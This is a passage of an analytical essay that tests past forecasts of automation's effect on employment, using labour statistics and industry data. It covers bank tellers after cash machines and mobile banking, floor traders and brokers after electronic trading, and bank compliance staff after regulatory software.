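Craig's figures allow a rough estimate of how much teller work the machines took over. If a teller needed two minutes for each of the 10 billion cash machine transactions of 1995, the work would have filled 333 million hours, or the time of about 170,000 full-time staff. But people use cash machines more often than they would have queued in a branch. The average transaction fell from about $100 in 1975 to $65 in 1995, despite twenty years of inflation, so customers were taking out much smaller sums each time. The machines therefore probably replaced well under 170,000 teller jobs.

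Another estimate assumes that, without cash machines, teller jobs would have grown as fast as all jobs. All jobs grew by 22 percent between 1984 and 1995, and at that rate there would have been about 605,000 tellers, some 60,000 more than there were. That shortfall includes the effects of everything else that happened to banks in those years. By either estimate, cash machines seem to have displaced tellers, but the growth of banking hid the loss.

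### How much was the law?

Deregulation, as well as lower teller costs, led banks to open more branches. Many states had long restricted where banks could open them, but relaxed those rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Conversable Economist adds this to Bessen's explanation, and Autor mentions it too, but neither says how much of the growth came from each cause. Narayanan and colleagues emphasize deregulation, saying it made the long expansion possible.

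Bessen's argument depends on how much of the growth in branches came from lower costs and how much came from the law. If banks opened more branches because cash machines made them cheaper to run, the machines created demand for tellers as well as removing it. If the law caused the growth, the machines only reduced demand for tellers.

Autor's figures can set rough limits on how cash machines affected the number of urban tellers, assuming that the machines caused the whole fall of a third in tellers per branch. If they also caused all the growth in branches, the net effect was the 7 percent fall worked out above. If they caused half of that growth, branches would have grown by only 20 percent without the new laws, and the net effect was a 20 percent fall. If they caused none of it, the net effect was a fall of a third. Cash machines did not increase the number of tellers in urban branches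 under any of these assumptions.

The first assumption overstates how many tellers the machines replaced, because the average number of tellers per branch can fall without any machine replacing anyone. For example, if a bank with one branch and 20 tellers opens a supermarket branch with four more, its average falls by 40 percent, from 20 to 12, even though it now employs 24 tellers. Banks opened many small branches like this, so some of the fall of a third in tellers per branch must be due to the new branches' size.

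Oks notes that the law did not count a cash machine as a branch, so banks could use machines to reach customers in places where they were not allowed to open an office. Part of the early growth in machines therefore came from banks getting around the rules on branches. When those rules ended, banks could open branches in those places.

Economists could estimate the effect of the law changes separately from that of cash machines, because states changed their laws in different years. They could compare the growth of branches and teller jobs in states that had just relaxed their rules with growth in states that had not yet done so but had access to the same machines. The difference would measure the effect of the law. Teller jobs grew while cash machines spread, but without such an estimate it is much less certain that the machines caused the growth.

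### What changed after 2010

Teller jobs had started to fall before 2010. The bureau counted 608,000 tellers in 2006 and 560,000 in 2010, a drop of 8 percent. The financial crisis and recession are the likely causes. But the decline continued after banks had recovered, to 503,000 tellers in 2016 and 339,200 in 2025.

Branch closures explain about half of the fall since 2010. From 2010 to 2023 the number of branches dropped by about 22 percent, from 90,000 to 70,000. From 2010 to 2024 the number of tellers dropped by 38 percent. The average therefore went from about 6.2 tellers per branch to about 5, a fall of 20 percent:

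0.78 × 0.80 ≈ 0.62

The dates do not match exactly, and the teller count includes credit unions while the branch count may not. But the drop in branches and the drop in tellers per branch are similar enough in size that neither can explain the whole drop in teller jobs.

Mergers do not easily explain why the number of American bank branches began to fall after 2010, though they are a popular explanation for the closures. When two banks with branches on the same street merge, they usually close one of them. But before 2010 the number of banks had already been falling for decades, mainly because of mergers, while the number of branches rose. Between 1988 and 1995 alone, the number of banks fell by more than 20 percent.

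Craig's research on acquisitions between 1984 and 1994 also suggests that takeovers had a small effect on employment. Three years after a takeover, employment at both the buyer and the bank it bought was about 6 percent higher on average, but most of these banks were growing anyway. After allowing for size, mix of loans and other differences, Craig found that a takeover reduced employment by 1 to 2 percent. These estimates are old, and mergers between very large banks with overlapping networks could well have eliminated more jobs.

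The crisis probably matters more for the timing. Narayanan and colleagues found that more branches opened than closed in every year from 2004 until 2010, and that the reverse was true in every year afterwards. The bureau's forecast of 13 percent more tellers by 2016 depended on banks continuing to open branches, so the crisis may have upset it before many people had a banking app. The crisis ended around 2010, so it is harder to see how it could explain the losses of the 2020s.

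The pandemic accounts for some of the losses. Banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020. In the household survey, the number of full-time tellers fell from 225,000 in 2020 to 173,000 in 2021, the biggest drop in the series. It has since recovered only a small part of that loss.

### The evidence on phones

The most detailed evidence that mobile banking closed branches comes from Narayanan and colleagues, who sorted branches into ten groups by how readily local customers move their money when interest rates change. In the most recent period, banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in the group with the most sensitive customers and less than 2 percent in the group with the least sensitive. At those rates, the first group would lose about 40 percent of its branches in ten years and the second no more than about 18 percent. The gap between the groups was smaller before the financial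 crisis and has widened since the pandemic.

The researchers attribute the pattern to differences among customers. Younger, better educated and more financially experienced households took up mobile banking quickly. They rarely visit a branch and can move their savings to another bank in minutes, so a bank that pays them low interest loses their deposits. A branch full of such customers earns less, and the bank loses little goodwill by closing it. The researchers also counted branch visits using mobile phone location data and found that visits fell steeply between 2019 and 2021, especially in areas with financially sophisticated residents.

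This is good evidence about which branches closed, but weaker evidence that phones were the cause. Customers who shop around for interest rates differ from others in many ways besides their use of banking apps, and they could have banked on a computer instead of a phone. The fall in visits also coincides with a pandemic, when people of all kinds stayed at home. Banks were also more likely to open branches in the same rate-sensitive areas, so some of the higher closure rate there reflects more turnover, not a greater net loss.

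A stronger test would use something that changed people's access to mobile banking and nothing else about them. Fast mobile networks reached some places years before others, often because of terrain and phone companies' plans. If branches closed sooner in places that got the network early than in otherwise similar places that got it late, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything but phones.

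The timing of the decline partly supports the phone explanation. Banks had offered online banking since the 1990s, yet the number of tellers grew until at least 2006. This suggests that banking on a computer was not enough to stop customers from using branches, though it may have helped make the later decline possible.

### Oks and the iPhone

In March 2026 David Oks published the strongest popular statement of the case that phones, not cash machines, destroyed the bank teller's job. He was responding to economists and politicians who use tellers as a reassuring example of what automation does to jobs. Vice President J.D. Vance, for example, had told an interviewer that there were more bank tellers than when the ATM was created. Oks replied that there were far fewer.

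Oks argues that a machine that does a worker's tasks inside an existing system rarely gets rid of the worker, because the system was designed around people and other parts of it still need them. Cash machines in or near branches did some of the tellers' work at a cost of 27 cents a transaction, compared with $1.07 for a teller. The branches still needed staff, and banks found other things for them to do. Banking apps removed the reason to visit a branch, and once customers stopped coming, tellers had nobody to serve or sell to. Oks points to Bank of America, which closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025 and whose chief executive called the iPhone a "game changer".

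Oks's figures of 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022 match the household survey, but they leave out part-timers, who were 27 percent of tellers in 2010. The survey is also a poor guide to the number of tellers. If three quarters of the 608,000 tellers in 2006 worked full time, there were about 456,000 full-timers, but the survey found 308,000. It may still be useful for dating the decline, though it shows full-time tellers falling 29 percent from 2010 to 2016, while the bureau's total fell 10 percent.

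The choice of series also affects his disagreement with Vance. According to Bessen's data, there were just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, the year after the first American cash machine. In 2025 there were 339,200, so Vance was literally correct if the two counts are comparable. He was wrong if the comparison starts in 1979, when cash machines were still rare and there were already 415,000 tellers. The share of all jobs is a better measure than the number of tellers. Tellers held about one American job in 240 in 1979 and about one in 470 in 2025.

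The contrast between the phone and the cash machine is also a little too simple. About half of the fall in teller jobs since 2010 came from surviving branches employing fewer tellers. Phones could have caused that too, by reducing visits. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects part of the coming decline to result from machines inside the branch, such as video kiosks and newer cash machines. On Oks's theory, machines like these, which do a teller's tasks within the existing system, should rarely eliminate the teller's job.

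Oks's main point holds despite these objections. The decline came when customers stopped needing the branch, and a forecaster who had counted only the tasks machines could do would have missed it. The published replies are thin, mostly readers' comments beneath the essay. One reader, Aman Agarwal, asked why phones had this effect when the internet and personal computers had not, even though online banking was already common in 2005. Agarwal suggested that apps arrived before most people had switched to banking by computer, and that an app can advertise loans and cards through alerts. If that is right, phones took over selling as well as cash handling, and selling had kept tellers employed after the cash machine arrived.

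Michael Gaard, a partner at Andersen Consulting in Minneapolis, came closest of the early forecasters to describing this. He told the Minneapolis Fed in 1992 that home computers were too expensive and too intimidating to change how most people banked. He thought banks should use devices people already used every day, the telephone and the television, and he expected such products within two or three years, and certainly by 2000.

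## Checking the forecasts for electronic trading

Exchange-floor traders were easier to replace than bank tellers, who kept their jobs for decades after the cash machine arrived because customers still came to the branch. Once a program could match buyers with sellers, neither side had a reason to send anyone to the floor. Some forecasters later predicted that stockbrokers would disappear too, and then that AI would shrink the whole securities industry. Those broader predictions have been much less accurate than the forecasts about floor traders.

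### What the programs took over

An electronic exchange ranks waiting orders by price, and orders at the same price by time of arrival. Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares at $20.03 and 400 at $20.05, and an investor sends an order to buy 500 shares at up to $20.05. The exchange's software matches the order with the 300 shares at $20.03 and then with 200 of those at $20.05, and reports the trade to everyone involved. On a traditional floor, brokers did all of this in person.

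Market makers offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. They used to set those prices by judgement, but programs now update them continuously. Dealers in bonds and currencies did similar work by telephone, and a customer would ring several of them and take the best price. Programs also took over the job of spreading a fund's large orders over the day, which traders used to do because asking for a million shares at once would push up the price.

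MIT Technology Review (2017) reported that algorithms first replaced people in trades where the market price was easy to see, and later moved to currencies and credit, which trade through less open networks of dealers. The research firm Coalition told the magazine that electronic trades brought in nearly 45 percent of revenue from cash equities, the ordinary buying and selling of shares. Other trades still brought in more than half, long after the first electronic markets opened.

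People still have to write the trading programs, maintain the price data, limit how much a program can lose and shut it down when it malfunctions. Sales staff still win customers, traders still handle positions that are hard to trade, and trading firms have hired more compliance staff.

Forecasts about trading floors are hard to check against official statistics because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts floor traders together with investment bankers and brokers. The dates when floors closed are a better guide. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange still had futures pits to close in 2015, 23 years after it introduced electronic trading. A 1992 forecast that the pits would disappear within ten years would have been right about the direction but more than a decade too early.

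### The predicted end of the stockbroker

In June 1999 Merrill Lynch, a large broker whose staff charged $200 to $300 for many trades, announced that customers could soon trade online for $29.95. The average commission at the ten biggest online firms had already fallen from $52.89 in 1996 to $15.75, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Order for Brokers*. Online accounts grew from 3.7 million in 1997 to 9.7 million in mid-1999, according to the SEC, the federal securities regulator.

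In the same Los Angeles Times article, Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, predicted that technology and competition would eventually eliminate the jobs of most brokers. "Most" can be read as more than half, but he gave no date. Other forecasts were even vaguer. In a New York Times article that discussed the "death of the broker," Eric Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft, agreed that online tools already threatened brokers.

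Bill Burnham, an analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston, told CBS News that at least 60 percent of trades would be online within a decade. But he was forecasting the spread of a technology, which would not necessarily reduce brokers' work, because they could stay just as busy with a smaller share of a growing number of trades.

The best test of Litan's forecast is the number of registered representatives, the people licensed to sell securities to the public for a brokerage firm. The number was 677,156 in March 2001, according to *Then and Now*, a collection of industry statistics. By the end of 2025 it had fallen 6 percent, to 639,723, according to FINRA (2026), the body that regulates American brokers.

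Comparing the wrong figures could still make Litan's forecast look right. Of the 639,723 brokers, only 307,921 were registered solely as brokers, and the rest were also registered as investment advisers. The 2001 figure includes both groups, so comparing it with 307,921 gives a misleading fall of 55 percent. Counting firms would also mislead, because the drop from 5,581 brokerage firms in 2001 to a little over 3,200 mainly left the remaining firms with more brokers each.

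Litan was right that brokers would lose much of the work of placing trades. Merrill responded in 1999 by offering advice and unlimited trades for an annual fee starting at $1,500. At the time, fewer than 10 percent of its customers had accounts that charged a fee instead of commissions. By 2025, 52 percent of registered representatives were also registered as advisers. Merrill said it would need as many as 20,000 brokers by 2005 under the new strategy, up from 14,800 in 1999. That forecast covered only one firm, so counts for the whole industry cannot show whether it was right.

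In 1995, Bill Gates wrote that brokers would probably have to do more than buy shares for customers, and that financial firms would still thrive while transactions soared, according to a record of the prediction at Elon University. He gave no numbers, but he was right about the direction of all three changes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2000) made the opposite error to Litan's. It projected that the number of securities sales agents would grow 41 percent, from 303,000 in 1998 to about 427,000 in 2008, because baby boomers were saving for retirement. Its *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, which leaves out the self-employed, lists 269,310 agents. The same survey's estimate for 2025 is 489,570, which is 82 percent higher.

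The number working in finance rose by the same percentage from 2007 alone. If finance employed about the same share of these agents throughout, their number hardly changed between 2000 and 2007. The projection for 2008 was therefore much too high, perhaps by 40 percent. The bureau then projected growth of only 15 percent for 2010 to 2020. That was probably too low, since at the average rate after 2007 the number of agents would have risen by nearly 40 percent in ten years.

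Growth in this mixed category does not mean that there are more traders.

### Separating crashes from machines

Share prices and trading technology both affect employment in the securities industry. Firms that cut staff in a crash usually hire again when prices recover, but jobs taken over by machines should stay lost.

The table uses the older figures from *Then and Now*, those for 2007 and 2009 from FINRA's *Statistics*, and FINRA's latest figures.

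| Period | Registered representatives | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to March 2001 | 191,000 to 677,000 | +255% |
| March 2001 to 2007 | 677,000 to 670,000 | −1% |
| 2007 to 2009 | 670,000 to 631,000 | −6% |
| 2009 to 2021 | 631,000 to 612,000 | −3% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 612,000 to 640,000 | +4% |

Two-thirds of the fall between 2007 and 2021 happened in the two years of the financial crisis, mainly because firms hired fewer people. The number of people entering the industry dropped from 68,682 in 2007 to 40,869 in 2009, while the number leaving rose by less, from 55,269 to 72,864.

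The slow decline in the number of registered representatives from 2009 to 2021 looks more like the effect of machines, because it continued while share prices were rising. But some of the people no longer counted probably still advise investors. By 2025, 94,562 people were registered only as investment advisers, and FINRA does not count them as registered representatives.

The number of representatives grew by about 5 percent a year for 25 years, as ordinary households bought shares and mutual funds, but stopped growing after 2001. The end of that growth may matter more than either decline. Without online trading, firms might have created many more jobs. But the share boom also ended in 2000, so the timing alone doesn't show how much online trading or the end of the boom contributed.

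The effect of crashes is clearer in New York's figures. Securities employment in the state fell 18 percent, from 217,000 jobs at the end of 2000 to 179,000 in 2003, according to SIFMA (2009), the securities industry's trade association. It had recovered to 211,000 by 2007, but fell to 189,000 by March 2009. In November 2025 the state had 219,100 securities jobs, slightly more than at the 2000 peak, according to SIFMA's *The Street, the City and the State* (2026). Electronic trading spread throughout those years, but employment rose and fell with the market.

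Large job losses are normal in a downturn. The New York State Comptroller found that New York City's securities industry lost about 20 percent of its jobs on average in the slumps of the early 1990s and early 2000s. A forecast that machines will remove a fifth of Wall Street's jobs could therefore seem correct after an ordinary downturn. A fair test would compare employment at two market peaks or two low points.

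### Goldman Sachs and its two remaining traders

Writers on automation often repeat the story that Goldman Sachs replaced 600 equity traders with machines and kept only two. The story comes from a talk that Martin Chavez, then the bank's deputy chief financial officer, gave at a Harvard symposium in January 2017.

MIT Technology Review reported the details the following month. The 600 traders had bought and sold shares for the bank's big clients on the US cash equities desk at Goldman's New York headquarters in 2000, when the desk was at its largest. *Chavez speaks at Harvard computer science symposium*, a news item from Harvard's engineering school, doesn't mention the desk or the city. It says Goldman employed 600 stock traders in 2000 and the whole firm now employs two.

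The short version also omits the 200 computer engineers who supported the trading programs. With them included, the desk's work occupied about 202 people in 2017, down about two-thirds or more from at least 600 in 2000. Chavez said that in currency trading, one engineer could replace four traders. At that rate, replacing 600 equities traders would have taken 150 engineers, 50 fewer than the number who supported the equities programs.

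Goldman's technology staff grew by far more than the desk shrank. According to Euromoney's *Banking*, the bank had 8,000 people in technology a few years before the talk, up from 3,000 in 1999. MIT Technology Review put the number at about 9,000 in 2017. Goldman had added eight to ten technology jobs for every trader the desk lost, but many of those people worked on other things and did not replace traders. "Technology staff" and "computer engineers" may also not be quite the same group. Euromoney called 8,000 close to a quarter of Goldman's employees, while MIT Technology Review called 9,000 about a third, which would fit only if the bank had shrunk by several thousand people.

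The comparison also starts in 2000, when the boom in technology shares peaked. New York's securities industry lost almost a fifth of its jobs over the next three years. Some of the 600 would probably have gone even without the programs, but the crash cannot explain why nearly all of them went.

Chavez also had reasons to tell the story, since he had been the bank's chief information officer and, according to the Harvard news item, compared Goldman to Google. Nothing suggests that his figures were wrong, but they describe a single desk that traded products with easily visible prices, the kind of trading where programs first replaced people. He also predicted that investment banking would be automated. Goldman had listed 146 steps in taking a company public, and he said many of them were "begging to be automated". He gave no number of jobs and no date, and said that the bankers who win clients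 would not disappear entirely.

### Opimas and 230,000 jobs by 2025

In 2017, *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*, from the consultancy Opimas, predicted that by 2025 AI would reduce the number of capital-markets employees worldwide by 230,000. Machines would replace around 90,000 people in asset management, the business of investing other people's money.

It is unclear whether the forecast allows for new jobs. Opimas expected technology and data firms to create nearly 30,000 jobs, and said elsewhere that such firms would replace a third of the jobs lost. But 30,000 is 13 percent of the 230,000 losses forecast. It is a third of the 90,000 losses in asset management, so the fraction may refer only to those.

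A later forecast helps to fill the other gap, the number of workers at the start. Finextra's *Up to a fifth of capital markets jobs at risk from automation* reported that Opimas expected 400,000 jobs, up to a fifth of the total, to disappear over the next decade. That implies a workforce of a little over two million, so the 2017 forecast amounted to a loss of about 11 percent.

The later forecast also changed as people repeated it. *The Transformative Impact of AI in Financial Markets* (2020) attributed to Opimas a cut of "400,000 to 1.7m jobs" by 2030. A loss of 1.7 million would be about 80 percent of the workforce of 2.1 million. The 1.7 million makes sense only as the number of people left after a cut of 400,000.

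There is no official worldwide count to check Opimas's 2017 forecast against, but American figures make it very unlikely that the forecast came true. The US securities industry employed 1,164,500 people in November 2025, according to SIFMA, 240,900 more than in 2015. That gain, some of which came before 2017, is about as large as the 230,000 jobs Opimas expected the world to lose. If Opimas's total of two million jobs included the American industry, the rest of the world would have had to lose more than a third of its jobs for the forecast to be right.

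SIFMA lobbies for the industry and likes to emphasise how many people work in it, but the job counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A more serious objection is that Opimas may have meant only the jobs that AI would remove, which other job growth could offset. In that case the forecast, like Nora and Minc's for French banks, cannot be checked against job totals. But Opimas also expected AI to lower banks' costs "notably through a reduction of overall headcount", which should show in the totals.

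Opimas had issued the larger forecast by June 2019, six years before the first one fell due. Murray (2019), in *Graduates with tech and finance skills in high demand*, quoted its co-founder Axel Pierron warning of "blood on Wall Street" if workers failed to adapt. He gave equity trading as an example of work that machines could do, which Goldman's desk had already shown. If the 400,000 job cuts forecast by 2030 had come at a steady rate, about 240,000 jobs would have gone by the end of 2025, almost the same as in the original forecast. The American industry instead gained 207,900 jobs between May 2021 and November 2025.

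### Right about the floor, wrong about the industry

Floor traders and dealers were a small part of the industry, so nearly all of them could lose their jobs without total employment falling. The 598 traders who left Goldman's desk were less than 2 percent of the bank's more than 30,000 employees. Programs did replace traders of easily priced shares, as forecast, but a forecast that they would replace everyone at the bank would have been wrong.

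| Forecast | Expected change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Litan, 1999 | Most brokers' jobs go "eventually" | Registered representatives down 6%, 2001 to 2025 |
| BLS, 1998–2008 | Securities sales agents up 41% | Little or no growth, 2000 to 2007 |
| BLS, 2010–2020 | Securities sales agents up 15% | Up 82% in finance, 2007 to 2025 |
| Opimas, 2017 | 230,000 fewer jobs worldwide by 2025 | US industry up 240,900, 2015 to 2025 |
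| Opimas, by 2019 | 400,000 fewer jobs by 2030 | Not yet due; US industry still growing to 2025 |

Securities employment has also grown over a longer period, by about a third since 2007, through a crash and the spread of trading algorithms. New York State had 211,000 securities jobs in 2007, about 90 percent of them in New York City. The city had 22 percent of the country's securities jobs that year, according to the Empire Center's *Wall Street employment trend not so terrific right now*. These figures imply a national total of roughly 860,000.

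Trading grew much faster. Investors traded 705 billion shares on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq in 2000, by the figures in *Then and Now*, or about 2.8 billion a day. In 2025 they traded 17.6 billion a day, about 6.3 times as many. The number of registered representatives per share traded therefore fell by about 85 percent:

6.3 × (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.94

The result matches the 6 percent fall in the number of representatives. But the calculation overstates how much more efficient representatives became, because programs now trade heavily with each other and many representatives never place a trade. Markets have also changed how they count volume. The calculation still shows how a very large drop in labour per trade can leave employment almost unchanged.

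Growth in money under management also supported jobs. American investment advisers registered with the SEC managed $176.8 trillion for 73.7 million clients in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *RIA industry hits record highs across the board in 2025* (2026). Assets had risen 22 percent in a year, but rising share prices add to the total without creating any work for advisers. The number of registered firms is a better sign of demand, and it has grown 3.7 percent a year for 25 years, to about two and a half times its earlier level. SIFMA counts nearly 400,000 financial advisers at brokerage firms.

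Defenders of the pessimistic forecasts can reply that an industry can trade more, earn more and pay more while employing few people. Tom Davenport of Babson College told MIT Technology Review that pay for Goldman's managing directors would probably rise because fewer junior people would share the profits. New York's figures partly support this. The average securities worker in New York City earned $505,677 in 2024, including bonuses, according to Caproasia (2026). The industry provided 2.7 percent of the state's private-sector jobs in early 2025 and 16.6 percent of its private-sector wages, so its workers earned about seven times as much on average as other private-sector workers. The state has about as many securities jobs as it did in 2000, although investors trade six times as many shares.

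The reply is weaker for the country as a whole, because employers have added most new securities jobs outside New York. The state's share of the industry's jobs fell from 34 percent in 1990 to just under 19 percent in 2025. Texas gained 30,100 securities jobs between 2015 and 2025, while New York gained 20,800. SIFMA blames New York's taxes and costs, an argument that serves its members' interests. Some of the jobs New York seems to have lost to automation may have moved to other states.

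The most recent losses in New York are harder to blame on the market. The state lost 7,800 securities jobs in 2025, or 3.4 percent, while the industry grew by 2.6 percent nationwide. Profits reached a record $65.1 billion that year and another $45.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *Wall Street profits soar to $45.9 billion in first half of 2026* (2026). Falling employment alongside record profits is consistent with machines replacing people, but also with firms moving staff to cheaper states. The November figures are also preliminary and often rise when the bureau revises them.

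## Checking the forecasts for compliance technology

Compliance software does only part of a compliance officer's job, whereas programs took over nearly all of a floor trader's. How much checking a bank must do also depends largely on the law. In 2017 consultants, software firms and bankers predicted that the software would remove thousands of compliance jobs, and one of them expected the largest banks to cut their compliance departments by half or more. But by official counts, American banks had about 70 percent more people in the two main compliance occupations in 2023 than in 2016. Those occupations include only a fraction of the people banks call compliance staff, so the counts are a weaker test of the forecasts than they were for tellers.

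### What compliance staff do

Compliance officers write policies, train colleagues, audit the organisation and investigate possible violations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers*. In a bank, some confirm the identity of new customers, which bankers call know-your-customer work. Others watch payments for signs of money laundering, or trades for market abuse, such as an employee buying shares just before a client's large order. Compliance staff also write the reports regulators require.

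Besides scanning payments, compliance software can verify identities by combining records from several sources, according to Deloitte's *Future of regulatory productivity powered by regtech*. Bain & Company's *Banking Regtechs to the Rescue?* describes how specialist firms build these tools by connecting a bank's own data with outside and public records, and use machine learning to make the results more precise. Deloitte and Bain both advise banks, so their descriptions are more reliable on what the software does than on how much it saves.

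### One alert, from the software to the person who clears it

Suppose a café usually deposits about $3,000 in cash a week. One week its owner deposits $9,500, $9,800 and $9,400 at three different branches. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and people who want to avoid the report often split a large sum into smaller deposits. The bank's software has a rule for this pattern, so it raises an alert.

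An analyst opens the alert, reads what the bank knows about the customer and compares the deposits with earlier months. If the café has just catered a festival, the analyst writes down the explanation and closes the alert. If nothing explains the deposits, the analyst passes the case to an investigator, who looks for linked accounts and may ask the branch what the owner said. A senior compliance officer then decides whether to send the Treasury a suspicious activity report. The bank keeps the file because government examiners may later ask why it closed an alert.

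The number of analysts depends on how many alerts the software raises and how long an analyst spends on each one. The table is based on an assumed 150 working hours a month per analyst.

| Situation | Alerts for analysts, per month | Minutes per alert | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10,000 | 30 | 33 |
| New software gathers the customer's file | 10,000 | 20 | 22 |
| The bank also adds stricter rules | 20,000 | 20 | 44 |
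| Software closes 60% of those alerts itself | 8,000 | 20 | 18 |

In the third row, each alert takes a third less time than it did at the start, but the bank needs a third more analysts. A bank has good reason to add rules, because a needless alert takes twenty minutes to check, while missing a criminal may lead to a large fine. The extra work here comes from regulators and the fear of fines, whereas in the example of the loan clerks it came from borrowers attracted by cheaper loans.

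The fourth row shows the case the optimists had in mind. To get there, a bank has to let software close alerts that no person has read, and the people responsible may hesitate to allow this. Half of the respondents to Thomson Reuters' *Cost of Compliance 2021* expected the personal liability of compliance professionals to increase in the following year.

### The predictions of 2017

In January 2017 Richard Lumb, head of financial services at the consultancy Accenture, said that automation could "take out thousands of roles" in anti-money-laundering work, and that this was coming "quite quickly", according to Finance Magnates' *Thousands of Jobs Under Threat as Banks Embrace Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The same week the bank Citi called compliance software a huge opportunity to cut costs. Later that year the finance chief of RBS, a British bank, told analysts that about 2,000 of its staff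 ran know-your-customer checks and that it would eventually need only a few of them, according to FinanceAsia's *Regtech doesn't kill compliance jobs; it complicates them*.

Peter Farley of Finastra, which sells software to banks, gave the most specific forecast. In Markets Media's *Compliance Seen Downsizing* (2017), he said that the largest banks had quadrupled their compliance departments, some to between 10,000 and 15,000 people, and would want to cut them "by half, or even three-quarters". Banks had hired many of these people to prepare for MiFID II, a set of European Union rules on financial markets that took effect in January 2018. Farley also thought automation would become easier if regulators published rulebooks that software could read, an idea the British regulator had begun to discuss.

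| Forecaster | Predicted change | Starting number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumb, Accenture | Thousands of anti-money-laundering jobs gone | None given | "Quite quickly" |
| RBS | All but a few identity-checking jobs gone | About 2,000 | Eventually |
| Farley, Finastra | Down by half to three-quarters | 10,000 to 15,000 at some of the largest banks | None given |

None of these forecasts gives a date that would let someone check it. Farley's is also less dramatic than it sounds, because a department that quadruples and then halves is still twice its original size, and one that quadruples and then loses three-quarters of its staff is back to its original size. He was predicting the end of a temporary surge in staffing as much as the effect of automation.

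Speakers at a FinanceAsia conference in Hong Kong disagreed at the time. Jenny Fung, a compliance chief at the bank ABN AMRO, expected software to rank alerts by risk and leave her colleagues more time to advise. Others said that banks would need people who understood data analysis to choose and run the tools, and that few compliance officers had that training. Mary Wong of the accounting firm PwC said banks needed "more people, more resources, more money". Her firm sells advice on financial crime to banks, so, like Farley, she had a stake in her answer.

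### What firms expected of their own teams

Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to compliance departments, asks compliance staff at financial firms each year what they expect over the next twelve months. Its survey is one of the few sets of forecasts about compliance jobs that cover a specific period. In *Cost of Compliance 2020*, 34 percent of respondents expected their team to grow and 7 percent expected it to shrink. In 2019 the figures were 38 percent and 3 percent, and in 2018, 43 percent expected growth.

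Optimism about hiring was fading, but in each year far more firms expected to add people than to lose them. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that the number of compliance officers did rise, at least in the United States. The country had about 274,000 in all industries around the time of the 2017 forecasts, according to tables from the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions, and 334,340 in May 2021.

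The survey can't show how many jobs were gained or lost, because it counts firms, not people. If 95 small firms each hired one more compliance worker and five giant banks with 10,000 each cut their teams by 5 percent, 95 percent of firms would have larger teams, but there would be 2,405 fewer jobs overall. This may matter in practice, because Radical Compliance's *Compliance Teams Still Have Money*, a commentary on another year's survey of more than 800 executives, reported that only 5 percent expected smaller teams but that the largest firms were cutting more than the rest.

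Thomson Reuters' *Cost of Compliance 2020 Survey Report Key Highlights* (2020) found that 60 percent of firms expected a larger compliance budget and 34 percent expected a larger compliance team. At least a quarter of firms therefore expected to spend more without enlarging their teams. Some of that money probably went on software, but 61 percent also expected senior compliance staff to cost more.

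Two large banks announced cuts in 2020. Credit Suisse planned to merge its risk and compliance departments and remove duplicated work, and HSBC was also looking to shrink its compliance team, according to i-aml's *Banks' targeting Compliance divisions for next big job cuts*. The reasons given included new software and a recession. The final outcome of Credit Suisse's plan can't be traced because UBS took over the bank in 2023.

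### Compliance jobs at American lenders

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts bank compliance staff mainly in two occupations, compliance officers and financial examiners. Financial examiners ensure that financial institutions obey the law, and banks employ far more of them than the government does.

For both occupations, the table's 2007 and 2011 figures cover banks and all other lenders. They come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2007 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the May 2011 edition. The 2016 and 2023 figures leave out lenders that take no deposits, such as mortgage companies, because the bureau published the 2023 figures that way.

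| | 2007 | 2011 | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officers | 9,910 | 10,260 | 9,520 | 14,050 |
| Financial examiners | 5,810 | 5,830 | 12,980 | 24,460 |
| Both, as a share of staff | 0.55% | 0.63% | 1.14% | 1.89% |

The combined number of compliance staff at these lenders rose 71 percent, from 22,500 in 2016 to 38,510 in 2023, while their total employment rose by about 3 percent. Halving compliance staff by 2023, as Farley thought likely, would have left 11,250, which is 71 percent below the actual number. A cut of three-quarters would have been 85 percent too low. The constant-share rule, which assumes compliance staff grow in line with total employment, gives about 23,200, or 40 percent too low. Farley's milder forecast missed by 1.8 times as much as the rule did.

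This test is harsh on Farley, who named no year and was talking about the largest banks worldwide. The counts also leave out most of the people he had in mind. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, all the deposit-taking banks in the United States together employed 7,870 compliance officers in 2016, fewer than the number Farley gave for a single large bank. CFA Institute's *The Regtech Revolution* (2017) reported an estimate by the Spanish bank BBVA that financial institutions had 10 to 15 percent of their staff working on compliance and controls, about ten times the share in the table.

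Much of the difference must come from definitions. A bank may count a clerk who photocopies passports, a programmer who maintains the alert system and an auditor who reviews the files as compliance staff, while the bureau counts them under their own occupations. Of these jobs, software is most likely to replace the clerk's. The bureau's counts are therefore good evidence that banks wanted more compliance specialists, but weak evidence about the routine jobs below them.

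### How much was regulation?

After the 2008 crisis, lawmakers wrote new rules for banks, and regulators fined them heavily for breaking old and new ones. Boston Consulting Group estimated that banks had paid about $321 billion by 2017 for failures that included money laundering and market manipulation. Other estimates are lower because they cover fewer years or fewer banks. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, citing the Financial Times, reported that JPMorgan added 4,000 compliance staff in 2013. Citi estimated in 2017 that the largest banks had doubled their compliance staff over five years while cutting total headcount by more than 10 percent. Software was spreading in those years, but banks don't seem to have treated it as a substitute for hiring.

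Only part of the extra money banks spend on regulation goes to jobs. In its 2014 results, Deutsche Bank reported €1.3 billion of extra regulatory spending and attributed €400 million of it to additional staff. The rest went to projects and one-off items.

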